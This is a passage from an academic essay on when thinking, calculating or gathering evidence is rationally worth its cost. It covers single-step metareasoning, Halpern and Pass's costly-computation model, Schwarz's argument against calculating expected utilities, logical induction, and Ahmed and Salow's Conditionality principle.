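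Recent work applies the same kind of analysis to language models, which can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before answering. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents and each page of reasoning costs 1 cent. If one page raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%, it is worth 2 cents and the user should pay for it. If a second page raises the chance only to 85%, it is worth half a cent, so on its own it isn't worth buying.

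### Valuing one step at a time

But a second page might be worth getting if it made a third page very useful. To find the exact value of a calculation, an agent has to consider every sequence of calculations that might follow it. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) report in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that decision analysts have usually avoided this by assuming that there will be only one more test. Russell and Wefald call the corresponding assumption for computations the single-step assumption. Under this assumption, an agent values each computation as if it were the last one before acting.

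The single-step assumption can badly undervalue thinking. Suppose the calculation that shows whether the rival is worth 14 or 2 has two stages, and the first always leaves the rival's rating at 8. The assumption gives the first stage a value of 0, so an agent who relies on it will never begin the calculation, even though the two stages together are worth 2.

Hay and colleagues give an example of an agent who starts deliberating but stops too early. The agent chooses between an act that succeeds half the time and a second act whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can simulate the second act as often as they like, and each simulation succeeds at the act's true rate. Let a real success add 1 to the agent's payoff and each simulation subtract 0.005.

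After one successful simulation, the second act has a 5/9 chance of success and is the better choice. One more simulation could not improve the choice, because a success would strengthen the case for the second act and a failure would only make the two acts equally good. Under the one-step rule, the agent therefore stops. But two failures in a row, which have a probability of 2/9, would make the first act better by 1/18. Being able to switch acts in that case adds about 0.012 to the expected value, while the extra simulations reduce it by about 0.007 on average, since the agent can stop if the next one succeeds.

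The best policy here is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and has a net value of 0.032. The one-step rule always stops after one simulation and has a net value of 0.023.

Hay and colleagues prove that if the one-step rule recommends some calculation, the best policy also recommends calculating, though perhaps something different. A positive one-step value is therefore a good reason to keep thinking, but thinking may still be worthwhile when the value is negative.

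Their example also shows that a rational agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Even certain knowledge of the second act's success rate would add only about 0.083 to the value of the choice. But successes and failures may keep alternating. Each time they are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues give this chance as 1/3, but each of the two orders has a probability of 2/9.) About one run in 650 therefore needs at least 18 simulations, which cost 0.09. The agent is right to continue at each point, because stopping would not recover what it has already spent.

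Such runs have to be rare. Hay and colleagues prove that, under the best policy, the average number of calculations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost per calculation. Here the limit is about 17, well above the actual average.

The one-step rule can work well in practice, even though Russell and Wefald show in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Their program for the board game Othello relied on this assumption and easily beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. The exact alternative is to choose the best calculations, which is always harder than solving the original problem, according to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024). This could lead to a regress in which each decision about what to compute requires still more computation.

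### Choosing a program instead of an answer

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, put the price of thinking directly into the utilities. In their model, an agent doesn't choose an act such as betting. They choose a program, which will calculate for some time and then produce an act. The utility depends on the act, on the state of the world and on how costly the program was to run. The expected utility of a program M is:

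EU(M) = Σ Pr(s) × u(s, M's output in s, M's cost in s)

The sum is over states, s, which determine the right answer, what the program would output and how long it would take. The agent can be uncertain about all of these. The penalty for using the program could be its running time, its memory use or the difficulty of thinking of it.

In Halpern and Pass's main example, an agent sees a number below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. There is no penalty for using a program that finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million), but using a slower one lowers utility by 10. Halpern and Pass don't state the utility of a wrong answer in this version, but we can set it at −10, since in their original version a wrong answer loses as much money as a correct one wins.

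An agent who thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not would get 0 on average by guessing, so they should pass and get 1. A quick test that finishes in time is worth using if it is right more than 55% of the time, because at 55% the expected payoff is 10 × 0.55 − 10 × 0.45 = 1, the same as passing. Suppose a program is always right but has only a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. Running it to the end is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (10 − 10) = 6.67. A program that runs the same test but passes if it hasn't finished by the deadline is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7.

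The model can also measure the value of learning a better method. If an agent who would otherwise pass learns of a program that is always right and always on time, their expected utility rises from 1 to 10, so the information is worth 9. If the number is instead chosen at random from those below 2⁴⁰, the same information is worth only about 0.75, because about 4% of these numbers are prime and a program that always outputs "not prime" already has an expected utility of about 9.25.

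This flexibility requires a strange set of states. The number 91 is not prime in any possible world. To represent someone who is unsure about it, Halpern and Pass include "impossible" states, in which a composite number is prime or a program stops sooner than it really would. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) explain why these states are needed in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. One very fast program always outputs "prime" and another always outputs "not prime", so for any given number one of them gives the right answer without doing any work. An agent certain of all mathematical truths would choose the right program immediately and would never spend time on a test.

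Impossible states let the calculation treat the agent's uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about a horse. But the model includes no standard for which credences in those states are reasonable, so an agent who is 90% confident that 91 is prime can apply the formula correctly and still give the wrong answer.

### The combination of a safe

Halpern and Pass argue that the usual value of information misses some of what people pay for. In their example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination is 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell the agent the first 20.

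These digits provide no evidence about the secret, since each of the 1,000 numbers is still equally likely. They are therefore worth nothing if we consider only how they change the agent's credences about the secret. But they reduce the number of possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent has time for 2²⁰ attempts, their chance of opening the safe without any digits is 2²⁰ / 2⁴⁰, or about one in a million, so trying is worth about 95 cents. With the 20 digits, the agent is certain to open it, so the digits are worth almost the full $1,000,000.

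Nearly all of this value comes from the last few digits, because each digit doubles the agent's chance of success. The first ten digits raise the expected value of trying to only about $977. The twentieth raises it from $500,000 to $1,000,000. A twenty-first would add nothing unless the agent also cared about finishing early.

The safe example shows that information can be valuable because it shortens a search, but it less clearly shows a gap in the standard theory. The combination is an ordinary fact about the world that even a perfect mathematician would not know. If we list the acts as sequences of at most 2²⁰ combinations to try, the standard theory also values the digits at almost $1,000,000. Halpern and Pass themselves treat the value of computational information as a special case of the value of information.

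Another of their examples is a better test because the missing step is purely mathematical. The agent will receive 100 for correctly guessing a number from 1 to 100, so a blind guess is worth 1. An informant multiplies two large prime numbers, tells the agent the product, and promises to reveal the secret number if the agent can find the two primes. The product determines the primes, so the conversation is worth 99 to a perfect mathematician, but it is worth close to nothing to someone who would need years to factor the product. Assuming logical omniscience therefore gives the wrong value for the conversation, and redescribing the acts cannot correct it as long as the agent is certain of every mathematical truth.

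Halpern and Pass also use the model to explain some apparently irrational habits. If absorbing evidence takes effort, a person will stop reading once the next piece is likely to take more effort than it is worth, so early evidence will count for more than later evidence. Two people with slightly different starting opinions may then stop at different points in the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. In one study, older Harvard professors who already had a health plan switched to new options much less often than new professors chose them. Someone with a satisfactory plan has less to gain from comparing the alternatives. These explanations show that such habits could be reasonable when thinking takes effort, but not that this is why people have them.

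### Thinking about what one wants

The calculations so far leave the agent's values fixed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* examines whether clarifying one's values is also worthwhile. It describes an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes that the important part is the seeds, and the baker realizes that it is the rind. "Dividing the orange" then splits into several more specific acts, one of which gives both of them what they want.

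The paper calls this value refinement. A person takes a roughly described act, distinguishes two ways of carrying it out, and rates each. The main assumption is a counterpart of condition M for values. The person's present rating of the rough act must equal the rating they expect it to have, on average, after reflection, so they can't expect thinking to make the act look better or worse overall.

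For example, suppose the arborist rates dividing the orange at 10, then finds on reflection that one way of dividing it is worth 14 and the other 6. If the two ways were equally likely under the rough description, its average value is still 10, but the arborist can now choose the first way and get 14. The paper proves that refining one's best act always has a strictly positive expected value before costs, if there is some chance that the finer acts will differ in value. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information does not have negative value.

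The stronger guarantee requires the strong assumption that the person can choose between the finer acts once they have distinguished them. A bettor can't choose "betting on Red Rum and winning", for example, even though it is a more specific and more attractive description than "betting on Red Rum". The gain in the orange example comes as much from noticing a new option as from learning what one values.

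When reflection has a cost, the paper recommends continuing as long as the next refinement is expected to gain more than it costs. If successive refinements are worth 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and each costs 0.8, the person should make the first three, for a net gain of 7 − 2.4 = 4.6. Considering only the next refinement is enough because the paper assumes that each is worth less than the one before, so once a refinement isn't worth its cost, no later one will be. That assumption may be wrong for someone reconsidering what they want from life, who could make no progress for months before finding an answer.

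## The view that calculating is never a rational option

People spend time or effort on a calculation because they don't know what the result will be. Standard decision theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz adds calculating to the options anyway and applies the usual formula. If calculating takes any time or effort, it never has the highest expected utility.

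### Schwarz's argument

A person at a fork can go left, go right, or calculate. Calculating means working out the expected utilities of the two directions and taking the better one, or going left if they tie. The world may be in one of two states, Bright or Dark.

The argument has two premises. The first is that calculating makes each outcome slightly worse but otherwise leaves it the same. The second is that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world, so that, for example:

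Pr(Bright & calculation leads left) = Pr(Bright) × Pr(calculation leads left)

If calculating lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount, c, it follows that:

EU(Calculate) = Pr(leads left) × [EU(Left) − c] + Pr(leads right) × [EU(Right) − c]

Suppose that going left is worth 10, going right is worth 6, and calculating first is equally likely to lead to either choice but reduces the value of each by 1. Calculating is then worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, which is less than the 10 for going left immediately. Calculating is worse than going left immediately whatever the odds, because a weighted average of 9 and 5 can't be more than 9.

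The formula uses the same credences in Bright and Dark for all three options. The argument therefore applies equally to evidential and causal choosers, as long as none of the options is evidence about the state.

The argument depends mostly on the independence premise. Suppose Bright and Dark are equally likely, left is worth 20 in Bright and nothing in Dark, and right is worth 12 in Dark and nothing in Bright. The direct options are again worth 10 and 6. If the calculation led the person to the better option for the actual state 80% of the time, it would be worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12) − 1 = 11.8, so they should calculate. Under the independence premise, the calculation's result is unrelated to the actual state, so it can't help them choose.

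Schwarz defends the premise by pointing out that the result depends only on the person's credences and utilities, which are the same whether the world is Bright or Dark. He accepts that there may be exceptions but thinks they would be highly unusual.

### An agent who already has the answer

Schwarz thinks the argument reveals a limit of the standard theory, which assumes that agents are logically omniscient. He doesn't conclude that people should stop calculating.

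Such an agent cannot have the even odds in the example. If they know their credences and utilities, and know that calculating leads to the option with the higher expected utility, then what they know entails that calculating leads left, so they are certain that it does. Calculating is then worth 9, and they would lose 1 unit of utility to learn something they already know.

This certainty follows from the laws of probability. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible world, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A person who obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

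Savage raised the same problem in 1967. He observed that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

Savage's complaint that the theory requires too much calculation is compatible with Schwarz's finding that it never recommends any. The theory requires a person to bet on the correct digit, which a real person can't reliably do without computing it. Yet computing it is never the best option, because the person could also bet on the correct digit straight away and save the effort.

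The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He noted that the difficulty applies to everything that follows from what a person knows. His solution was to require B to be at least as probable as A only once the person has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof.

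Omniscience can even be incompatible with choosing the best option. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) describes an artificial agent with two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it will choose, and would therefore know that the other one is better. If it will choose the first, the second would pay 1. If it will choose the second, that option pays 0, which is less than the certain 1/2.

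### Calculating instead of following one's instincts

One reply is that Schwarz's argument wrongly compares calculating with going left or right. Going left and going right are acts, while calculating is a process for choosing between acts. Other processes include trusting one's instincts and looking for the option with the best worst case. If nobody can go left without using some process, calculating competes with those other processes and not with going left.

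In the example, someone whose instincts pick the better direction 60% of the time can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 from following them. Calculating always finds the better direction, but the effort reduces its value from 10 to 9. That is still more than 8.4, so they should calculate. If their instincts were right 80% of the time, following them would be worth 9.2, and they would do better not to calculate.

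This reply seems sensible, but Schwarz doubts that a person has to choose a process first. If they did, they would presumably also need a process for choosing that process, and so on, and this series has to stop somewhere. If someone can start calculating without having chosen a way to decide whether to calculate, it is unclear why they can't simply go left. Both actions would have some psychological explanation, such as habit or instinct, so having one doesn't set calculating apart. Schwarz doesn't rule out that someone could rescue the reply.

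In a comment below his post, Schwarz suggests that Halpern and Pass's model, where an agent chooses a program instead of an act, is a version of this reply. But their agent can choose a program that immediately outputs "prime", which is equivalent to going straight left, and a slow test can still do better than this program. So calculation is worthwhile in their model because the agent can be unsure which output is correct, not because the agent chooses a process instead of an act. Schwarz also suspects that this uncertainty is the part to examine.

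### Being unsure of a mathematical fact

The other reply is to give up logical omniscience. Schwarz argues that a person who doesn't know the result of a calculation must either not know their own credences and utilities, or have incoherent credences, meaning credences that break the laws of probability. The first possibility doesn't help much, because they need those credences and utilities to do the calculation. That leaves the possibility that their credences are incoherent.

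Once we allow this, the independence premise can fail. In the original version of Halpern and Pass's bet, an agent can say whether a number is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. Suppose the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not. A guess then has an expected value of $0. The agent also has a test that is always right but takes $100 worth of effort.

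| | Probability if independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prime, and the test outputs "prime" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Prime, and the test outputs "not prime" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Not prime, and the test outputs "prime" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Not prime, and the test outputs "not prime" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Value of testing and then answering | −$100 | $900 |

The payoff and the test result both depend on whether the number is prime, so they are correlated, and testing is much better than passing. Testing would still be worth $500 if the test were right only 80% of the time.

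The same applies to the bettor who works out Red Rum's odds, as long as they trust their sums.

But this doesn't cover every calculation. Suppose the person at the fork has a credence of 0.37 in Bright. Left pays $83 in Bright and nothing in Dark, and right pays $41 in Dark and nothing in Bright. The person knows these numbers but hasn't multiplied them. Left is worth $30.71 and right $25.83. The multiplication gives no information about whether the world is Bright, so the independence premise holds even for someone who is bad at arithmetic. If the sums take 50 cents' worth of effort, doing them and then going left is worth $30.21, less than going left at once.

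We can explain in two ways why this person might still do the sums. One is to compare calculating with what they would otherwise do, as in the first reply. If they would toss a coin, they can expect only $28.27. The other is to treat the expected utilities themselves as unknown quantities, as computer scientists do when they work out the value of a computation. Neither explanation uses Schwarz's formula, so giving up omniscience doesn't by itself justify calculating one's own expected utilities.

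### States that are mathematically impossible

If a person can have a credence of one half that a number is prime, we need to explain what sort of probability this is. Halpern and Pass explain it by including impossible states in their model, such as one in which 91 is prime. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to philosophical work by Hintikka (1975) and Rantala (1982) on "impossible" possible worlds. Cozic later used impossible states too, to remove logical omniscience from models of rational choice, in *Impossible states at work* (2005).

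The laws of probability still apply to these states. The agent's credences that 91 is prime and that it is not prime add up to 1, and the formula for expected utility works as before.

It is hard to decide how much mathematics each state should obey. If a state can contain any combination of claims, the agent's credence that 91 is prime can be unrelated to their credence that 7 × 13 = 91, and almost any opinions are allowed. If every state has to contain all the consequences of the basic rules of arithmetic, 91 is not prime in any of them, and the agent is omniscient again. We could exclude only contradictions that the agent can find within a certain number of steps, but we would need a reason for choosing that number.

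*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the more basic objection that estimates based on limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them also takes computation. For example, if two claims exclude each other, someone with credences of 0.3 and 0.4 in them should have a credence of 0.7 that one of them is true. But it may take a long proof to show that the claims exclude each other.

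### Learning to put a price on mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues allow an agent's credences to violate the laws of probability on any particular day, as long as nobody with limited computing power can go on profiting from the agent's mistakes forever.

"Logical Induction" treats the agent's credences as prices in a market. If the agent's credence in a mathematical claim is 50%, it will buy or sell for 50 cents a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are programs that use each day's prices to decide what to buy and sell, and their running time can grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of days so far. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

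Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. It simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades could gain almost nothing.

Many features of good reasoning follow from this one requirement. If there is no quick way to predict remote digits of π, the agent's credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. If it stayed at 15%, a trader could keep selling shares in these claims at a profit. The agent also learns to recognize patterns before it has proofs. Given an easily generated list of provable claims, its credence on day n in the nth claim approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof takes far longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

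But these guarantees hold only in the long run. An agent could have absurd credences for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit in that time. The known bounds on how fast the credences improve are poor, so the theory doesn't guarantee a sensible credence about one particular number today.

Logical induction also doesn't solve the problem of when to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't "think about what to think about". ARCHES adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation an agent will need for a given task, which someone deciding whether to start a calculation would want to know.

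### Whether more thought can be trusted

The value of thinking depends on something like condition M, the condition that people trust their later credences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove two approximate versions of that condition for logical inductors.

The first is that the agent's present credence is close to the average of the credences it expects to have later, and the gap shrinks to zero over time. This eventually rules out cases like that of the bettor whose credence is 0.5 but who is sure that half an hour's thought will raise it to 0.7.

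This is weaker than condition M. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an agent that has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and is sure that its credence will later be 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The average of its later credence is still 0.5, but every change moves it away from the truth. In the primality bet, this agent would lose $1,000 every time it acted on its later opinion.

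The second result also rules this out. Roughly, if the agent supposes that its later credence in a claim will be above p, its present credence in the claim, given that supposition, is at least about p. So a logical inductor comes to trust its own further thinking, though again only in the long run.

The exact form of condition M can't hold for every claim. It fails for the sentence "My later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If your later credence is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false. So your present credence in it, given that your later credence will be 0.5, should be 0, not 0.5 as condition M requires. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the agent take account of its later credence only to a limited precision. If the agent supposes only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, its credence in the sentence on that supposition is roughly 0.5.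 The problem doesn't affect the primality bet, since whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anyone will believe about it.

A more recent proposal, in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), is closer to the situation of someone considering one piece of reasoning. It concerns procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments and may revise the estimate when given another argument. The paper defines a property called iterated estimation. If a procedure's estimate from one argument is 90.5, then its estimate, given only that argument, of what it will estimate after a second argument should also be 90.5. This resembles the first of the two results for logical inductors, but it applies to each added argument and not just in the long run. However, iterated estimation is a requirement, and defining it doesn't provide a procedure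 that meets it.

### Choosing by track record

An agent with good credences about mathematics still needs a rule for acting on them. Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's credences fails because it is hard to say what would happen if the agent acted differently. If an agent never takes some option, its credences about what that option would lead to are never tested. Making the agent occasionally choose at random would fix this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require random choices.

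The argument starts with an agent that can either take a certain payoff of 0.6 or receive the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, as its payoff. The standard theory recommends computing the digit, which is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems rational.

Their theory is about an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

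- On average, in the long run, its estimates aren't higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and can go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall far enough short of the promises.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new remote digit of π and a guaranteed payment x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The payment always yields x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, they yield at least that much on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least about 1/2 as well. Since the agent can't go on overestimating, it has to earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. To do this, it must nearly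 always take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above 1/2.

An agent of this kind could also learn when to calculate. Suppose it faces the primality bet repeatedly, and one of its options is to run the test and then answer, which guarantees $900 after the effort is deducted. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option with a guaranteed reward, it will come to earn at least that much on average, so it would learn not to pass or guess.

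These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem because they judge a recommendation by the rewards that follow when they act on it, and one-boxing is followed by larger rewards. They generally choose as EDT recommends in similar cases too. They maximize expected utility when it is feasible, but they aren't designed to do so.

The theory shares the main limitation of logical induction, because an agent can satisfy it while making any number of bad choices at the start. It also covers only the reward for the present decision, so an agent would see no value in a calculation that helped only with a later one. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody could produce a theory of how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

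### Why an incoherent agent should maximize expected utility

Schwarz's last objection is that if a person's credences are incoherent, we can't assume that they should calculate whenever doing so maximizes expected utility, because expected utility may not be the right standard for them.

For example, suppose someone is 90% confident that 91 is prime. They are certain that 7 × 13 is not prime, but haven't noticed that 7 × 13 is 91. They would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 91 is prime, and nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if 7 × 13 is prime. These tickets always pay the same amount. The expected utility of buying one therefore depends on how the seller describes it, so "maximize expected utility" doesn't give this person a single answer.

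The usual arguments for expected utility don't settle the matter. One is that people whose credences break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. But no real person could avoid all such losses. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can inflict one on anyone who doesn't know some mathematical fact that the bookmaker knows.

Another argument starts from axioms about rational preference and proves that anyone who satisfies them acts as if they were maximizing expected utility. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) extends this approach to people who aren't logically omniscient. It derives the set of states from the person's own preferences and shows that an expected utility representation exists under very weak conditions. This makes it easier to describe such people as maximizing expected utility,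 but if nearly anyone's choices can be described this way, the description gives little reason to think that the choices are rational.

A good track record is a reason to calculate that doesn't depend on coherence. Someone who has used a primality test on thousands of numbers, and has benefited overall even counting the effort, has good grounds for using it again. But people often have to decide whether to think further about an unfamiliar problem that they will face only once, and then they may have no relevant record.

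## Whether one chooses a single step or a whole plan of inquiry

Someone who decides to listen to a tip might be choosing only to listen, and will decide later whether to bet. Or they might be choosing a whole plan, such as "listen, bet if the forecast is favourable, and otherwise keep the dollar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes inquiry in the first way, as a single action with an expected utility. But that expected utility depends on what the person will do after the inquiry, so to calculate it we need to know what determines the later choice.

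In everyday cases it makes no difference. Suppose again that Red Rum's tipster forecasts a win half the time, and that a $1 bet is worth 0.6 after a favourable forecast and −0.4 after an unfavourable one. The bettor has four plans that begin with listening:

| After listening | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Bet whatever the forecast | 0.10 |
| Bet only if it is favourable | 0.30 |
| Bet only if it is unfavourable | −0.20 |
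| Never bet | 0 |

The best plan is to bet only after a favourable forecast, and the bettor will still want to follow it after hearing the forecast. Ye proves in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the best plan always matches what the person will want to do after learning the answer, provided that they maximize expected utility and update by conditional probability, the possible answers are mutually exclusive, and the acts give no evidence about the states.

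When a person's later preference conflicts with their plan, they can respond in two ways. As Dziurosz-Serafinowicz explains, a sophisticated chooser reasons backwards: they predict what they will choose at the last stage, then evaluate the earlier step given that prediction. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if they later prefer something else.

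### Looking while bound to a plan

An evidential chooser refuses the free look inside Newcomb's opaque box because they expect to take both boxes afterwards. Suppose the person can bind themselves to look and then take one box whatever they see, and the predictor is 99% accurate about people who do this. The million will be there 99 times in 100, so looking is worth $990,000, the same as declining. The free look therefore lowers expected winnings only because of the choice that follows it.

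A bound person might gain from looking. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the person would do on seeing the million, again with 99% accuracy. The person could plan to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. This plan is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. That is $10 more than taking one box without looking, because the person collects the $1,000 when the predictor has mistakenly left out the million.

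We have to specify what the predictor forecasts because this plan makes the prediction come true either way. If the box is full, the person takes one box, and if it is empty, they take both. So knowing only that the predictor is nearly always right about the final act would not tell us how often the box is full.

A causal chooser can benefit from committing to a plan too. In the version of Finkelstein's boxes where the two coins match 80% of the time, anyone who looks will bet no matter what they see, so looking is worth −0.5 by their credences before looking. If they could commit to betting only if they see heads, looking would be worth 0.2. Since not looking is worth 0, CDT tells a sophisticated chooser not to look and a resolute chooser to look.

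Maher shows that CDT never recommends against free observation if the person can control their later choices. Let A* be the best act without looking. The person can plan to look and then do A* anyway. CDT weights the states by the same credences, Pr(K), whether or not a plan includes looking, and a free look doesn't change what A* would bring about in any state. So "look, then do A*" is worth the same as A*, and the best plan that includes looking is worth at least as much.

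This argument doesn't work for EDT, which weights each state by its probability given the whole plan. "Look, then do A*" can be worse news than A* alone. In the example of the bettor who wants a tip because the horse looks unwell, a favourable forecast has a probability of only 0.1 given that they listen. Listening and betting only on a favourable forecast is worth 0.06, and listening and betting regardless is worth 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.30. Both are worse than betting straight away, which is worth at least 0.10. Being resolute doesn't help this bettor, because the bad news comes from wanting the tip, not from what they do after hearing it. Control over later choices therefore removes all of CDT's reasons for avoiding free information, but only some of EDT's.

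Choosing a whole plan can be a disadvantage even for a causal chooser. In the example of the psychologist's note, a complete plan must be either to pick a particular box or to follow the note. Planning to pick either box is worth only $0.50, so CDT recommends reading the note, which is worth $0.90. A causal chooser who instead predicted that they would pick a box as they normally do would leave the note unread and get the full dollar.

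### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow think the truth behind "look before you leap" is about plans rather than looking. According to their principle, Conditionality, a rational agent will make their act depend on the true answer to any question whenever they can do so freely.

Suppose you can bet on heads or on tails for the next toss of a coin that might be biased. If you can also make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, you have four options:

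- Bet on heads if it rains and heads if it doesn't.
- Bet on heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't.
- Bet on tails if it rains and heads if it doesn't.
- Bet on tails if it rains and tails if it doesn't.

The first and last options don't depend on the weather, so they amount to the two original bets. The longer menu therefore contains every option on the shorter one, and its best option must be at least as good as the shorter menu's best. With m acts and n possible answers, the longer menu has mⁿ options, always including the original m.

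This proof assumes much less than Good's. It requires only that people rank their options consistently enough for a number to represent the value of each, not that they maximize expected utility. Someone with the Allais preferences can accept the proof. They prefer the certain million to the gamble, and they can keep it by choosing it whatever the answer is.

The principle also applies when nobody learns anything. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that can detect what the coin is made of. You could instruct it to bet on heads for one metal and tails for another, without finding out which metal it was.

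The possible answers must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with the instruction to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive. Nobody can follow this instruction for a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is Japanese and has four-wheel drive, and it doesn't cover a Citroën 2CV, which isn't Japanese and doesn't have four-wheel drive.

On this view, looking first is a good idea when it makes a person's act depend on the answer in the way they would now choose. The look must give the complete answer to some question, and the person must then act as they would have planned for that answer. A glance at the unmarked clock doesn't completely answer any question. In the Allais case, the person does learn a complete answer, but then makes a choice they would have ruled out in advance. The evidential chooser who looks inside the opaque box has the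 same problem. They learn exactly what is there and then take both boxes, although in advance they would have chosen to take one whatever was there.

The proof treats "bet on heads whatever the weather" as the same option as betting on heads. Ahmed and Salow define an act by the prize it gives in each possible world, so this is true by definition. But for an evidential chooser, choosing one arrangement over the other can itself be evidence about the outcome. If people mostly ask for bets that depend on the tipster's forecast when their horse looks unwell, asking for one is a bad sign, even if it includes the option of ignoring the forecast. The principle is therefore less obvious for someone who accepts EDT.

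### Comparing better and worse evidence

Ye argues that Conditionality is also too weak. You already know how a double-headed coin would land, so you can make your act depend on the answer to that question without waiting. Deciding immediately whether to take an umbrella therefore also makes your act depend on the answer to some question, so Conditionality doesn't tell you to wait for a free weather forecast first.

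Ye proposes that you should prefer the more informative of two free sources of evidence if you are certain to carry out whichever of the resulting plans you now judge best. Choosing without any evidence is the limiting case, in which one of the sources provides no information.

To say when one source is more informative than another, Ye uses a standard that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951. A source is less informative if we could reproduce its results by taking the results of the other and adding noise. Let e be a result from the better source, f a result from the worse one, and g(f | e) the chance that the noise turns e into f. Then, for every state K and every f:

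Pr(f | K) = Σ g(f | e) × Pr(e | K)

The sum is over all results e. The chances g(f | e) must be the same in every state, because otherwise the noise would carry information of its own.

Suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%, whether the day is wet or dry. If you take an umbrella whenever the weaker forecast is for rain, you will have one on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. You can get the same result from the stronger forecast by taking an umbrella 7/8 of the time when it predicts rain and 1/8 of the time when it doesn't. The probability of having one is then 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8 on wet days and 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2 on dry days. But no way of using the weaker forecast will give you an umbrella on 90% of wet days and only 10% of dry ones.

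In general, you can imitate any plan based on a worse source by adding the noise to the better source's result and then following the plan. The better source therefore allows every pattern of action that the worse one does, and in some decisions it allows more. Ye also proves the converse, that a source is more informative than another if it allows every pattern that the other does in every decision, and more in some. The rest of the argument is the same as for Conditionality, since adding options can't make the best available option worse.

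Ye's principle is about people who carry out their plans, so it doesn't require them to update correctly. In Neth's example, Ann refuses to watch a coin toss because she might commit the gambler's fallacy and make a bad bet. If she were certain to keep to a plan of not betting, watching the toss would do her no harm, however badly she reasoned.

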